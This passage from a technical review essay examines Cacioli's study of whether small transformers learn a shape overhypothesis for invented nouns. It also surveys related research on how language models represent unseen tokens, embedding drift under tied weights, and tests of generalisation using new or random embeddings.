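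Ding and Zhang's best evidence that the models can use the stated direction is that changing the question raised accuracy. Qwen2.5-7B was right 98.8% of the time when it chose between "A causes B" and "B causes A" as lettered options, and 26.3% of the time when it answered an ordinary yes/no question about the same stories. The correct option seems always to have come first, so a bias towards the first letter could have raised the score. That bias is unlikely to explain the whole increase, because accuracy stayed below 40% when the lettered options were "yes" and "no" and the correct one was again first.

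## Does encoding known words help a model with new ones?

Language models can fail to retrieve facts about words they saw often in training, and words they never saw are a harder case. In *Exemplar Retrieval Without Overhypothesis Induction*, Cacioli (2026) trained small language models on the shapes of invented objects and tested them on objects with new names. A linear probe could read the known objects' shapes almost perfectly from the hidden states, but the models did no better than chance on the new objects. Cacioli concludes that the models memorised examples without learning the general rule. However, the main test can't support that conclusion because it required information that no learner could have had. The results of a further experiment, which replaced embeddings, suggest a different problem, that the models could hardly tell the new names apart.

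### What is an overhypothesis?

A child who learns that balls are round and blocks are square may also learn that objects with the same name usually have the same shape. A generalisation about what kind of rule to expect for a new category is called an overhypothesis. Kemp, Perfors and Tenenbaum (2007), in *Learning overhypotheses with hierarchical Bayesian models*, explain it with an example from the philosopher Nelson Goodman. Someone empties several bags of marbles and finds that some contain only black marbles and others only white ones. They then draw a black marble from a new bag. One marble would normally be little evidence about the rest, but because each earlier bag held only one colour, it is reasonable to expect the other marbles in the new bag to be black too.

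The overhypothesis also covers colours that have not come up before. If the first marble from a new bag is green, someone who has learned that each bag has a single colour will expect more green ones. Someone who has learned only that bags are either all black or all white will not know what to expect.

Kemp and colleagues built a statistical model of an ideal learner that acquires overhypotheses from data. The learner estimates two things about bags in general. The number α describes how mixed the bags tend to be, with a value near zero meaning that each bag has almost a single colour. The list β gives the average share of each colour across all bags. For given values of α and β, their model implies that the next marble from a bag has colour k with probability

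(marbles of colour k drawn from this bag + αβₖ) / (all marbles drawn from this bag + α)

The ideal learner was trained on ten all-black and ten all-white bags, then shown one black marble from a new bag. It predicted that about 99% of the new bag would be black. A version that could not learn α and β predicted 75%.

Young children seem to make similar inferences about shape. Kemp and colleagues describe an experiment by Smith, Jones and colleagues, who taught 17-month-olds the names of four kinds of object. They used two examples of each kind, which had the same shape but differed in size, colour and texture. Eight weeks later, the researchers showed the children an object of an unfamiliar kind and asked them to find another of the same kind among three objects. The children chose the one with the same shape 70% of the time, and 65% in a repeat of the experiment, compared with the 33% expected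 from guessing.

With both the marbles and the children, the learner sees one example from the new category before answering.

### Invented nouns and their shapes

Cacioli's training texts describe 32 kinds of object in sentences such as "A blicket is a mundi zeppo frell thing." Here "mundi" is the shape that all blickets share, and "zeppo" and "frell" are a colour and a texture, which vary from one blicket to the next. Each feature has ten words, and each kind of object has 12 to 16 examples. Another eight nouns appear only in the tests.

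The study compared this "Regular" text with seven variants. In one variant, "Scrambled", the feature that stays the same differs from noun to noun, so there is no general rule about shape. Cacioli trained transformers of three sizes, from 3.4 to 25.6 million parameters, five times on each kind of text, for a total of 120 runs. All the models had tied weights.

Each test question offers two words, and the model is right if it gives the correct one a higher probability. For a known noun, the wrong option is another word for the same feature. For a new noun, the options are the shape Cacioli assigned to it and a different shape.

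| Test | 3.4 million parameters | About 10 million | 25.6 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known nouns, Regular text | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| New nouns, Regular text | 51.8% | 51.6% | 51.0% |
| New nouns, Scrambled text | 53.0% | 53.8% | 50.4% |

In a second test of known nouns, the models could answer with any word in the vocabulary. One of the five runs produced the correct shape for 66% of the questions. The other four produced a shape word about 65% of the time but never the correct one. Cacioli suggests that these models had learned the sentence pattern better than the individual nouns.

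That is hard to reconcile with perfect scores on the two-option test. If some wrong shape outranked the right one in 52 of 80 questions, the chance that a wrong option picked at random from nine was never that shape is (8/9)⁵², or about 0.2%, in each run. Cacioli scored the two-option test against the noun–shape pairs that each run had been trained on, but doesn't say whether the free test was scored the same way. The four zeros may therefore come from scoring it against the wrong pairs.

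### Could an ideal learner beat 50%?

Cacioli also ran Kemp and colleagues' ideal learner on the training texts and reports the value of α it inferred from each. The formula then gives the probability of the correct shape for a new noun, assuming the ten shapes are equally common.

| Training text | α | Probability with no example | Probability after one example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regular | 0.005 | 10% | 99.6% |
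| Feature-swap (shape stable for some nouns, texture for others) | 0.17 | 10% | 87% |
| Scrambled | 0.78 | 10% | 61% |

In the main test, the models got no example. An ideal learner would learn from the Regular text that every zull has the same shape, but not which shape. It would give each option a probability of 10% and be right half the time.

No other strategy would do better. Suppose a question offers "sallo" and "mundi" as the shape of a zull. If the experimenter assigned shapes at random, both words were equally likely to be right, and nothing in the training text indicates which one is. A learner could do better only if the assignment followed a pattern, such as certain shapes being more common among both known and new nouns, and the paper describes no such pattern.

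Before training, Cacioli set the criterion for success at 15 percentage points above chance, which no learner could have reached. The ideal learner would also have failed this test, so its recovery of the regularity from the text does not support Cacioli's conclusion that the models' failure must reflect a limitation of how they learn. For the same reason, we learn little from the fact that accuracy did not improve with model size or with more of the training text, or that the result held in all eight kinds of text. Cacioli also reports that accuracy was 2 to 3 points higher for texts that named the objects more often, but this difference did not survive statistical correction and was probably noise, since there was nothing in the text to find.

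### What did the probe measure?

The probe had to pick the correct shape out of ten from the hidden state at the point where the model predicts the shape word. It was trained and tested only on known nouns. In the largest models, accuracy rose from 83–87% in layer 1 to 99.2% in layer 6. With shuffled labels, accuracy was 11.5%. Cacioli takes this gap as confirmation that the models encode the link between a noun and its shape, not just which noun is in the input.

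We can't tell whether the gap shows this, because Cacioli doesn't report whether the same nouns appeared in the probe's training and test data, or whether the labels were shuffled per noun or per item. The shuffle matters because a probe that recalls nouns keeps its score only when the labels are shuffled per noun.

The reported numbers suggest that either the labels were shuffled per item, or no noun appeared in both training and test data. The probe had 80 examples, from at most 32 nouns, split into three parts that took turns as test data. Suppose 16 nouns had two examples each and 16 had three. With a random split, about 80% of the test examples would then involve a noun from the training data. A probe that only recalled each noun's label would score about 82%, counting lucky guesses on the rest, and would do equally well after a per-noun shuffle. The reported score after shuffling was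 only 11.5%.

The Scrambled models make the first possibility more likely. Shape was a stable feature of only some of their nouns, yet the probe still scored about 87%. Recall would explain this score, but only if the probe's training data included those nouns. The paper doesn't explain how nouns without a stable shape were labelled, so this explanation is uncertain.

The models' own answers are better evidence than the probe that they had linked nouns to shapes. In the two-option test, both options are words for the same feature and the rest of the sentence doesn't favour either, so the models could only be right every time by using the noun. The probe adds little, because a late hidden state just before the shape word has to indicate which shape comes next.

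This also limits another of Cacioli's conclusions, that the models match sentence patterns instead of using nouns. That conclusion rests on the feature-swap text, in which some nouns have a stable shape and others a stable texture. For the texture nouns, the models were right 98% to 100% of the time when the question used the usual sentence pattern and 14% to 24% when it gave only the noun. The pattern helps a model choose the right kind of feature. But a noun on its own is unlike the training sentences, and Cacioli accepts that the models may have defaulted to shape words.

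### Replacing the embeddings of the new nouns

Cacioli next compared the models' hidden states for different nouns. In layer 6, the average cosine similarity was 0.728 between two known nouns and about 0.999 between two new nouns, so the models represented all the new nouns almost identically. When Cacioli replaced the new nouns' embeddings with those of known nouns, the similarity fell to 0.735.

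Cacioli concludes that the untrained embeddings caused the problem, not the layers that process them. But the experiment could hardly have come out differently, because a model can distinguish input tokens only by their embeddings. If "zull" receives the embedding of "blicket", the network gets the same numbers for both words and must compute the same hidden states. The hidden states of the "new" nouns, and the similarity between them, are therefore those of known nouns.

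The replacement is a useful check for mundane errors. For instance, it rules out that the sentences about new nouns differed in some other way that made the hidden states alike. It can't show whether the later layers could handle a new noun that had its own distinctive embedding. Testing that requires giving the noun such an embedding.

Treating all new nouns alike is also what an ideal learner would do before seeing any examples. The similarities suggest that the models treated each one as a typical noun. On average, a new noun had a similarity of 0.821 to a known noun, which is higher than the 0.728 between two known nouns. This can happen if the new nouns lie near the middle of the known ones. With every vector scaled to length 1, the average of 32 known nouns has a length of

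√((1 + 31 × 0.728) / 32) ≈ 0.86

Dividing 0.821 by 0.86 gives the cosine similarity between a new noun and the average known noun, which is about 0.96.

The similarity becomes a problem once the model is given an example, because the model must then connect the example with one new noun and not the others.

### Why unseen tokens can end up alike

According to Cacioli, the new nouns are indistinguishable because their embeddings "were never updated during training". This is unlikely to be literally true of models with tied weights. It also wouldn't explain the similarity very well, because training normally starts from random embeddings, whose cosine similarity is usually close to zero.

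The updates to the output vectors suggest another explanation. With tied weights, as Press and Wolf showed, these updates also change the embeddings of unseen tokens. Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk (2025), in *Better Embeddings with Coupled Adam*, set out the calculation. If h is the final hidden state, p is the probability that the model gave a token and η is the step size, basic gradient descent changes the token's vector by

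+η(1 − p)h if the token was the correct one

−ηph if it was not

An unseen token is never correct, so every step pushes it away from the current hidden state.

For example, suppose that half of the hidden states are (3, 1) and the other half are (3, −1). Two unseen tokens start at (0.1, −0.2) and (−0.2, 0.1), with a cosine similarity of −0.8. If both have about the same probability throughout, the pushes on the second number cancel out and those on the first add up. After a total push of (−3, 0), the tokens are at (−2.9, −0.2) and (−3.2, 0.1), and their similarity is 0.995. Nothing in the training text linked them; they became similar because the shared push is much larger than their original difference.

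Gao, He and colleagues (2019), in *Representation Degeneration Problem in Training Natural Language Generation Models*, proved a more general result about words that never appear, treating the rest of the model as fixed. If some direction points away from every hidden state, as (−1, 0) does in the example, training can move such a word's vector that way without limit. Such a direction exists exactly when no weighted average of the hidden states equals zero. Gao and colleagues argue that this is almost always true in practice because of how models rescale their hidden states.

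A penalty on large weights stops the movement at a finite point. Since all unseen words receive almost the same pushes, their vectors should end up similar in length as well as direction.

Even very improbable tokens take steps of normal size in most language models, because these models learn with Adam. This method divides each update by the typical size of recent updates to the same parameter, which removes most of the difference in step size between probable and improbable tokens. With basic gradient descent, a token with a probability of 0.0001 would move a hundred times less than one with a probability of 0.01, so unseen tokens might hardly move.

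Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk show that this rescaling can shift the embeddings of the whole vocabulary. Under basic gradient descent, the changes to all the vectors at each step add up to zero, so the average embedding stays where it is. Adam's rescaling stops the changes from cancelling out, so the average moves. In their models with 125 million parameters, trained on 20 billion tokens, the average embedding was 82% as long as a typical embedding. When they made Adam use the same scaling for every token, the figure fell to 3%.

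In *Rare Tokens Degenerate All Tokens*, Yu, Song and colleagues (2021) tested the effect of the pushes on rare tokens by switching those pushes off. They trained a six-layer transformer on Wikipedia text and measured how evenly the embeddings spread out, on a scale where 1 means equally in all directions. The rarest fifth of the vocabulary scored 0.198 after normal training, and 0.831 when the researchers never updated those embeddings from their random starting values.

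They then divided the updates to a rare token into three parts:

- a pull towards hidden states that come before the token itself
- a push away from hidden states that come before common tokens
- a push away from hidden states that come before other rare tokens

Removing the last of these did not help, and the score for rare tokens fell to 0.15. Yu and colleagues conclude that the push away from the contexts of common tokens is the main cause. A token that never occurs gets no pull, so it should be affected even more than a rare one.

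*Fishing for Magikarp* (2024) describes the same drift in much larger models. The paper covers tokens that are in a model's vocabulary but rarely or never appear in its training text. It notes that the output vectors of these tokens receive similar updates and come to share a direction. When the input and output weights are not tied, only weight decay, which gradually shrinks all weights, changes the tokens' input embeddings.

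Cacioli's models had tied weights and were trained with a version of Adam that includes weight decay, so a shared drift probably made the new nouns alike. This is an inference, because the study reports the similarity of the hidden states, not of the embeddings. Weight decay might instead have shrunk the new embeddings until they hardly affected the later layers. Cacioli's explanation also depends on the new nouns having their own tokens, or at least pieces that never occurred in training. But the tokeniser was of a kind that normally splits unfamiliar words into smaller pieces, and those pieces might have had trained embeddings.

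Comparing the new nouns' embeddings before and after training would show whether they drifted, and retraining the models with untied weights would test whether the drift matters. Cacioli's statement is right in one respect under either account, because the training never gave a new noun any update that reflected its meaning.

### One example of a new noun

Cacioli also ran a test closer to the one for children. The prompt gave an example, "A zull is a sallo lavo glaven thing", then asked about a zull. The average rank of the correct shape improved from 5.65 to 4.28. In a control prompt that gave the same example but asked about a different new noun, the rank was 4.33. Because the benefit was about the same, Cacioli concludes that the example only made certain words more likely in that sentence pattern and taught the models nothing about zulls.

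The control can't separate these explanations. The hidden states for two new nouns had a similarity of 0.999, so the control presented the model with almost the same question. Even a model that could learn from the example would have given both nouns the same answer if it could not tell them apart.

But confusing the nouns doesn't explain why the benefit was so small. A learner that had the overhypothesis and mistook the other noun for "zull" would have ranked "sallo" first in both cases. If the ranks are among the ten shapes, guessing would give an average rank of 5.5, and the models improved on that by little more than one place. This small improvement is the study's best evidence that the models had not learned to apply the rule about shape to a new noun.

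The training gave the models little reason to learn to look for a noun's shape in an earlier sentence. Each known noun always had the same shape, so a model could do well by storing 32 pairs in its weights. Cacioli makes a related point, citing Kawata and colleagues, who found that repetitive training data leads transformers to rely on the position of words, while more varied data leads them to look up relevant content. Cacioli accepts that models trained on more varied sentences might fail differently or not at all.

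A fairer test would give each new noun a distinct embedding and one example, then ask about that noun and about another new one. If a model had learned the overhypothesis, it should predict the example's shape for the first noun, but not its colour or texture, and should not transfer the shape to the second noun. Comparing models trained on the Regular and Scrambled texts would show whether this behaviour came from the regularity or from copying. The ideal learner would give the example's shape a probability of 99.6% after the Regular text and 61% after the Scrambled one.

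### New words in larger models

Cacioli's study shows that small transformers can learn 32 noun–shape pairs perfectly from repetitive text and still treat unseen nouns as nearly identical, and that one example then helps them very little. Its accuracy results do not show whether larger models would do better. The paper suggests they probably would not, because accuracy did not change between 3.4 and 25.6 million parameters, but that accuracy comes from the test that no model could pass, so it would have stayed at 50% at any size.

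Large models also rarely have the same problem with embeddings. Their tokenisers split an unfamiliar word into pieces that appeared many times in training, so the model receives a distinctive combination of trained embeddings. For example, *Would you still call this Dax?* (2026) tests models that handle both images and text, using invented names that are each three tokens long.

*Can Language Models Induce Grammatical Knowledge from Indirect Evidence?* (2024) trained language models and asked them to judge the grammar of sentences containing invented nouns, some made from familiar pieces and others completely new tokens. When the nouns could take the plural ending "s", the models' accuracy was mostly above 80% to 90%, even without extra training sentences about those nouns. The models probably relied on the "s" to tell singular from plural. This helped with both kinds of noun, but more with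 those made from familiar pieces.

Large models can also use a definition in the prompt to learn a new meaning for a phrase made of familiar words. *Dancing with Deer* (2025) defined ten invented expressions, such as "to wink at Pringles", for models including GPT-4o, and the models interpreted all ten correctly in new sentences. Ten expressions is a small sample, and a definition provides much more information than the single example in Cacioli's test. Because the expressions were made of ordinary words, the result also doesn't show that models can use a completely new token.

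Lepori, Johnston and colleagues (2026) come closer to the idea of an overhypothesis in *An Algorithmic Account of Few-Shot Concept Induction in Language Models*. They gave five models with 1 to 7 billion parameters lists of four words from one category, such as birds or prime numbers. The models raised the probability of other members of the category much more than that of unrelated words. To do this, a model has to work out which of the four words' many shared properties is relevant.

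Lepori and colleagues asked whether the models work this out afresh for each list or rely on general knowledge about which features tend to matter. They measured how the hidden state for the last word changed when the other three came before it, and tried to predict this change from the average of the four embeddings. They compared three kinds of prediction:

- A rotation of the average embedding keeps every feature equally important.
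- A single linear transformation can strengthen some features and weaken others, but it does so in the same way for every list.
- A small neural network can treat each list differently.

On new lists from known categories, the linear transformation did far better than the rotation and about as well as the neural network or better. In most layers, it reached over 80% of the highest score possible for a method that ignores word order. It also did better than the rotation on categories that weren't used to fit it. This suggests that the models have learned from many categories which features are usually worth comparing, which is like knowing that shape usually matters for named objects.

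The highest possible score was only about 0.6 in cosine similarity, so much of the change in the hidden state depended on the order of the words. The categories were also mostly familiar, and every word on the lists was a single token with a trained embedding. The models could therefore use what they had already learned about each word, which Cacioli's models could not do for a new word like "zull".

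## What happens when a new word is given a usable embedding?

Cacioli's experiment could not show how a model would handle a new noun with a distinctive embedding. Other researchers have added such nouns to trained models, giving each one its own token and embedding and usually freezing everything else. If the model then uses the word correctly in new sentences, it must be applying something it had already learned from other words. This is closer to a test of generalisation than a probe's accuracy on held-out data, because the model itself makes the predictions.

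### One sentence for each new word

In *Testing for Grammatical Category Abstraction in Neural Language Models*, Kim and Smolensky (2021) took two tokens that were in BERT-large's vocabulary but had never appeared in its training, and trained the embedding of each on a single sentence. Calling the new words "blick" and "dax", one pair of training sentences was "A blick needs two people" and "She dax at the group". They then tested BERT on new sentences such as "The colonel [blank] us to a hotel", where it was right if it gave "dax" a higher probability than "blick". They tested all six pairings of nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs, with 200 test sentences for each. Average accuracy ranged from 67.3% for nouns against adverbs to 88.1% for nouns against verbs, compared with 50% for guessing.

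Kim and Smolensky point out that their method needs no separate classifier, which avoids the usual doubts about probes. The arithmetic is closer to a probe's than this suggests. BERT has tied weights, and the test sentences contain a blank instead of the new words, so the final hidden state h at the blank doesn't depend on either new embedding. BERT's choice depends on the sign of

(blick's vector − dax's vector)·h + a constant

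This is the formula for a linear probe whose weights are the difference between the two new vectors. In basic gradient descent, learning to predict "blick" pulls its vector towards the hidden state at the blank in its training sentence. The test therefore largely measures whether a new blank is more like the blank in the noun sentence than the one in the verb sentence.

This is still better evidence than an ordinary probe score, because two training sentences are far too few to memorise which contexts take a noun. The method can succeed only if BERT already gives similar hidden states to contexts that call for the same kind of word. It also uses the same score that BERT uses to choose between real words.

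The learning was slow, however. The best results came after an average of 51 passes through the two sentences, whereas English speakers often work out a word's category after hearing it once. Kim and Smolensky also used another 200 labelled sentences to decide when to stop training, so the method drew on more than the one training sentence per category.

They call success on their test necessary but not sufficient for abstraction. BERT might pass because the new noun's embedding resembles that of one known noun, without treating nouns as a group.

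### Placing new words among known ones

In *Abstraction via exemplars?*, Misra and Kim (2023) addressed this concern by choosing embeddings without training. They took 500 known words from each category and reduced their embeddings to two dimensions, where words of the same category occupied the same region. They picked 20 random points from each region, converted them back into full embeddings and assigned them to new tokens. They then ran Kim and Smolensky's test on BERT.

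| Categories | Accuracy after training on one sentence each | Accuracy after placement, with no training |
|---|---|---|
| Noun and verb | 88.1% | 81% |
| Noun and adjective | 83.1% | 80% |
| Noun and adverb | 67.3% | 89% |
| Verb and adjective | 87.3% | 70% |
| Verb and adverb | 78.7% | 87% |
| Adjective and adverb | 71.2% | 93% |

Placement did better than training on every pair that included adverbs. BERT's hidden states therefore distinguish adverb contexts quite well, and training probably did worse because one sentence wasn't enough to find a good embedding for an adverb.

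Many points in each region worked, so success didn't depend on copying one word. Misra and Kim also found that the embeddings trained on single sentences moved towards the region of the right category, whatever their starting values. They argue that behaviour that looks like an abstract rule can arise from the way a model compresses many examples, so the two explanations can both be true.

### New nouns and a new verb

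In *How Abstract Is Linguistic Generalization in Large Language Models?*, Wilson, Petty and Frank (2023) tested how far this kind of generalisation extends. They taught BERT, DistilBERT and RoBERTa two new nouns, "thax" for something that people spray or load, and "gorx" for where it ends up. They trained only the embeddings of these two words, on 12 sentences of one form, such as "I sprayed the thax onto the door". They then tested the models on 78 sentence structures, including "The gorx was sprayed with the thax".

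The models gave the right noun a higher probability than the wrong one in 81.0% to 89.2% of cases. Accuracy was 4.5 to 9.7 percentage points lower when the order of the nouns differed from their order in the training sentences.

The embedding of "thax" had become similar to those of words for substances, and the embedding of "gorx" to those of words for countable objects. The models' predictions for the new nouns also correlated at 0.77 to 0.79 with their original predictions for such words. The models already had information about where a word like "paint" can appear in active sentences, passives and questions, and they probably applied it to the new words because the embeddings were similar.

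A verb unlike any existing verb removes this shortcut. Wilson and colleagues invented "blork", which took six nouns only as subjects and six others only as objects. They chose nouns that the models did not clearly prefer in either position. Every training sentence had the form "The [subject] has always blorked the [object]".

Training only the verb's embedding failed even on these sentences, but this doesn't rule out that some embedding would have worked. The researchers hid the verb during training in the final experiment, and if they also hid it in the first attempt, its embedding could not have affected which nouns the models predicted. They then trained all the weights, with a penalty for changing the models' predictions on ordinary text. The table shows the range of accuracy across eight models. Guessing would give 50%.

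| Sentence type | Example | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Training sentences | The [subject] has always blorked the [object] | 76–89% |
| Active, subject first | Similar sentences, including yes/no questions | 64–80% |
| Active, object first | Which [object] has the [subject] blorked? | 49–65% |
| Passive, subject first | Which [subject] was the [object] blorked by? | 41–54% |
| Passive, object first | The [object] was blorked by the [subject] | 21–56% |

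Seven of the eight models scored below 50% on passives with the object first. They seem to have learned that certain nouns come before the verb and others after it, which gives the wrong answer when a passive reverses the order.

Another possible explanation for the errors on passives is that the models treated "blork" like "cost", a verb that has no passive and with which they made similar errors. This doesn't explain the poor results for active sentences with the object first, since even verbs like "cost" allow those. Wilson and colleagues expect people to pass the test but know of no study that has checked. The models were small and old by current standards, so newer ones may not fail.

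Training only the embeddings may not be enough even with far more data. *In-Place Tokenizer Expansion for Pre-trained LLMs* (2026) added tokens for languages that a model's tokeniser had handled poorly, and trained only their embeddings on 600 billion tokens of text. The rest of the model still needed further training to make full use of the new tokens.

### Can a model read the new word?

The noun experiments tested whether a model could predict a new word in a blank. Reading a new word is a different task because the word's embedding has to pass through every layer and affect what the model predicts elsewhere in the text.

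Karidi, Zhou and colleagues (2021) tested this in *Putting Words in BERT's Mouth*. They started from a sentence with an ambiguous word, such as "The event is in London", where "in" introduces a place. They searched for a new input vector, called a pseudoword, that would give "in" the same final hidden state as its ordinary embedding did. They then hid "London" and had BERT predict the missing word. BERT's first choice fitted the intended meaning in 39.8% of 94 sentences with the ordinary embedding and in 77.6% with the pseudoword.

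The pseudowords mostly failed outside the sentences they were fitted to. When the researchers fitted one to "for" in "The book is for reading" and then used it in place of "for" in "The cup is for [blank]", BERT might still predict "reading", or something incoherent. For a fairer test, they created pseudowords for six meanings, using 14 sentences for each, and tested them on nine other sentences.

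| Vector used for the ambiguous word | BERT's first choice was right |
|---|---|
| Its ordinary embedding | 31.5% |
| The average of pseudowords fitted to single sentences | 11.1% |
| One pseudoword fitted to all 14 sentences together | 57.4% |

BERT's weights were the same in all three cases, so a failure in a new sentence can come from the vector rather than a missing ability. Averaging may have failed because it produced vectors unlike any that BERT can interpret. When Karidi and colleagues moved a pseudoword's vector in random directions, its meaning gradually faded, and they sometimes reached "sense voids", where BERT's predictions made no sense. With "The event is in Canada", BERT still predicted countries after small changes, but after large ones it predicted words such as "annual" and "amateur".

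*(V)LMs generalize beyond surface co-occurrence* (Studdiford and Misra, 2026) reports better results with two Qwen3-VL models, which handle both images and text. The researchers added one token for a new creature and another for its plural, here called "wug" and "wugs". Because the plural had its own token, the models couldn't use the "s" as a clue. In one version, the captions were identical except for the new word, and only the pictures showed whether there was one creature or several. In another, there were no pictures, and the text indicated the number, as in "The wugs shook their tails". The researchers trained only the two embeddings, on 30 examples in total.

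They then measured whether the models preferred the right verb in sentences about wugs, with up to three misleading nouns between the subject and the verb. Both models did better than chance in every condition, though not as well as with real nouns. The result is more impressive for the words learned from pictures, because nothing in their training text showed which verb they take.

Tied weights probably helped, because learning to predict "wugs" from a picture also changes the vector these models use when "wugs" appears in the input. Studdiford and Misra leave models with untied weights to future work.

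They also tested whether perturbations designed with real nouns would work on the new ones. Before adding the new words, they found directions for singular and plural using distributed alignment search, mean differences and logistic probes. All of these directions still shifted the choice of verb when the subject was a wug, whether the models had learned the word from pictures or from text. Adding a probe direction is weaker evidence than it looks, because a large push just before the verb could make the verb plural whatever the subject is. Interchange along the direction from distributed alignment search is more informative. It replaces the value along that direction with the value from another sentence about wugs, so it can work only if the new singular and plural differ along a direction found using real nouns.

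### Random embeddings

All these methods give the new word an embedding that already carries some information. In *Dual Process Learning*, Anand, Lepori and colleagues (2024) removed that information by using random vectors. They use the term "structural in-context learning" for the ability to solve a task from sentence structure, whatever the embedding contains. For example, word order in "The gluck is wug" is enough to show that "gluck" is a noun and "wug" an adjective.

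They studied three versions of BERT at many points in their training. At each point, they trained a linear probe to tell nouns from adjectives in ordinary sentences, then tested it on sentences of the form "The [noun] is [adjective]". In one test, both words had random embeddings. In another, the swapped-slot test, a real noun and adjective traded places, as in "The happy is dog", so each word's usual category conflicted with its position.

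In layer 7, where the probes did best on ordinary text, accuracy on random embeddings rose sharply early in training and fell to chance by the end. On the swapped sentences, the probes similarly tended to label words by position at first and by their usual category later. Layer 7 also lost most of its advantage over the embedding layer, which has no access to context, and did so sooner for common words than for rare ones.

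Anand and colleagues conclude that the models lose the ability to use structure alone as they store more information in the embeddings, but the probe results don't quite establish this. A hypothetical classifier adds up two pieces of evidence and outputs "noun" if the total is positive. The noun position always contributes +1. The word's embedding contributes a positive amount for a noun and a negative amount for an adjective, and the size of this contribution grows during training. For a random embedding, the contribution is drawn from a bell curve centred on zero, with a standard deviation equal to the usual size of a real word's contribution.

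| Stage | Contribution of an ordinary word | Total for an adjective in the noun position | Random embeddings labelled "noun" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | ±0.5 | +0.5, so "noun" | 98% |
| Late | ±3 | −2, so "adjective" | 63% |

The evidence from position is the same in both rows. The late classifier does badly on random embeddings because their meaningless contribution outweighs the positional evidence.

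The probes may have learned to rely on the usual category indicated by a word's embedding. This would work well in ordinary sentences, where position and usual category nearly always agree. A probe's accuracy on random embeddings could then fall even if the hidden states still contained the information about position. Training a new probe on sentences with random embeddings would show whether they did.

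Other experiments in the study avoid the problem by testing the model's own answers. Pythia-1.4B had to complete arguments of the form "All X are Y. All Y are Z. Therefore, all X are", and was correct if it gave Z a higher probability than Y. When X was an ordinary letter, accuracy became almost perfect during training. When X had a random embedding, accuracy rose early and then fell below chance. GPT-2 large scored only 0.02 with a random embedding, so it nearly always gave Y the higher probability. A model would make this error if it repeated whatever had followed X the first time, which would mean that it had recognised X as the same word but applied the wrong rule.

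### Resetting the embeddings

Anand and colleagues also trained small transformers on an artificial language, where they could control how the models learned. Each model saw a noun and an adjective around the word "is", followed by one of the two words again. It had to work out whether the repeated word was the noun or the adjective and write the words back in the matching order. With ordinary training, accuracy on random embeddings again rose and then dropped to zero.

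To prevent this, they used active forgetting, a method from earlier work that replaces the embedding table with new random values at regular intervals, here every 1,000 steps. Each reset erases what the model has stored about each word, so it has to learn a procedure that works with whatever vectors it receives. Accuracy on new random embeddings became almost perfect.

Resetting the embeddings throughout training prevents the model from keeping useful facts about words in them. Anand and colleagues therefore tried resetting them only during the first part. The models then learned the categories of common words, while still using context for rare and new ones.

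They adapted the method for GPT-2 large. They trained the model for another 2,000 steps on Wikipedia text, replacing about 10% of the tokens at each step with random embeddings, and then restored the original embedding table. Accuracy on the arguments with a random X rose from 0.02 to 0.927, while accuracy with ordinary letters fell only slightly, from 0.933 to 0.923. The same amount of training without random embeddings left accuracy on random X well below chance.

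### A missing rule or an unfamiliar input?

A failure on random vectors could mean that the model has no rule for the task, or that it has a rule that doesn't work on vectors so unlike its usual inputs. The GPT-2 result favours the second explanation, because the model could already complete the arguments with ordinary letters and its further training used Wikipedia articles, not logic exercises. That training probably taught the model to apply an existing procedure to a wider range of inputs.

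Results from the artificial language support the same conclusion. In most versions, the models still used context to some extent for swapped real words, even when their accuracy on random embeddings was zero. After ordinary training, the embeddings of nouns and adjectives formed separate groups, far from the random starting values. The models lost the ability to handle random embeddings at about the time a probe could first read the category from the embeddings.

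Resetting did not remove the dependence on familiar inputs either. Models trained this way did well on random vectors from the distribution used for the resets, but much worse on vectors from a different distribution, such as numbers spread evenly between 0 and 1. It may be unrealistic to expect any network to handle every possible vector, but a rule that works only within a certain range is less general than "whatever the embedding contains" implies.

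One practical response is to start new embeddings within the normal range. Studdiford and Misra used random values with the same average and spread as the embeddings of 56 known nouns. *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization* (2025) trains new words to bring out a chosen behaviour in a frozen model, starting from the embeddings of unrelated existing words.

The artificial language also required the model to write the new words as well as read them. In *To See the Unseen*, Lazić, Fowl and colleagues (2026) separate these two abilities. They trained transformers to solve logic problems step by step, then replaced the symbols with tokens that had never appeared in training. With a single new symbol, ordinary transformers skipped it or wrote a familiar one instead, because they had learned never to write it. Adding attention heads that copy input embeddings directly to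 the output solved this, provided training had used enough different symbols.

When every symbol was new, copying wasn't enough, partly because the new tokens' vectors had become nearly identical. Lazić and colleagues prove a condition under which this happens. For two unseen tokens, each step of basic gradient descent gives

new distance ≤ (1 − ηλ + ηr²p) × old distance

Here η is the step size, λ is the strength of weight decay, r is the greatest length of the final hidden state and p is the highest probability that the model gives either token. The vectors move closer together whenever r²p is less than λ. In the trained models, λ was 0.001 and r² was roughly 1,000, so this condition holds only when p is below about one in a million. The models were trained with a version of Adam, which the proof doesn't cover, but the vectors still became much more alike, even without weight decay.

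Freezing or repeatedly resetting the embeddings kept them distinct, and the models could then handle problems made entirely of new symbols. Keeping embeddings distinct may explain part of the benefit of resetting, but similar embeddings can't explain the original failures that Anand and colleagues found, because the new embeddings in their tests were random vectors, which are almost certain to differ from one another. The studies' results also differ on resetting only at the start. In the logic problems, ordinary transformers lost the ability to handle new symbols once the resets stopped, and only those with the extra copying heads kept it.

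Google's Gemma 3 models show the same effect on a larger scale. They include 99 tokens reserved for later use. In the 1-billion-parameter version, the average cosine similarity between these tokens' embeddings was 0.78, compared with 0.09 for ordinary tokens. In the three larger versions, the average for reserved tokens was between 0.23 and 0.33. When Lazić and colleagues fine-tuned the smallest model on logic problems, it took about 5,000 steps to reach 90% accuracy with the reserved tokens as symbols, and fewer than 500 with letters or adjectives. The similarity may only partly explain this difference, because letters also have useful meanings from earlier training.

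### Tracing the effects of one altered example

Another way to test generalisation is to teach a model something new about a familiar word and see where else its behaviour changes. Rozner and Shain (2026) do this in *Perturbation* by changing the model's weights rather than perturbing embeddings or hidden states. For example, they fine-tune a model for one to five steps to prefer "A glam quacks" to "A duck quacks", then measure whether "glam" has also become more likely in place of "duck" in other sentences. If the model distinguishes the bird from the food, the change should spread mainly to sentences about the bird.

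For a small step of basic gradient descent, the effect on another sentence is approximately

change in its score ≈ step size × (gradient for the altered sentence · gradient for the other sentence)

A gradient gives how strongly a score depends on each weight, so a change to one prediction spreads to the other when both depend on the same weights in the same way. The researchers don't have to choose a direction or a layer, but predictions for two sentences can also depend on the same weights for superficial reasons, such as the sentences containing the same tokens.

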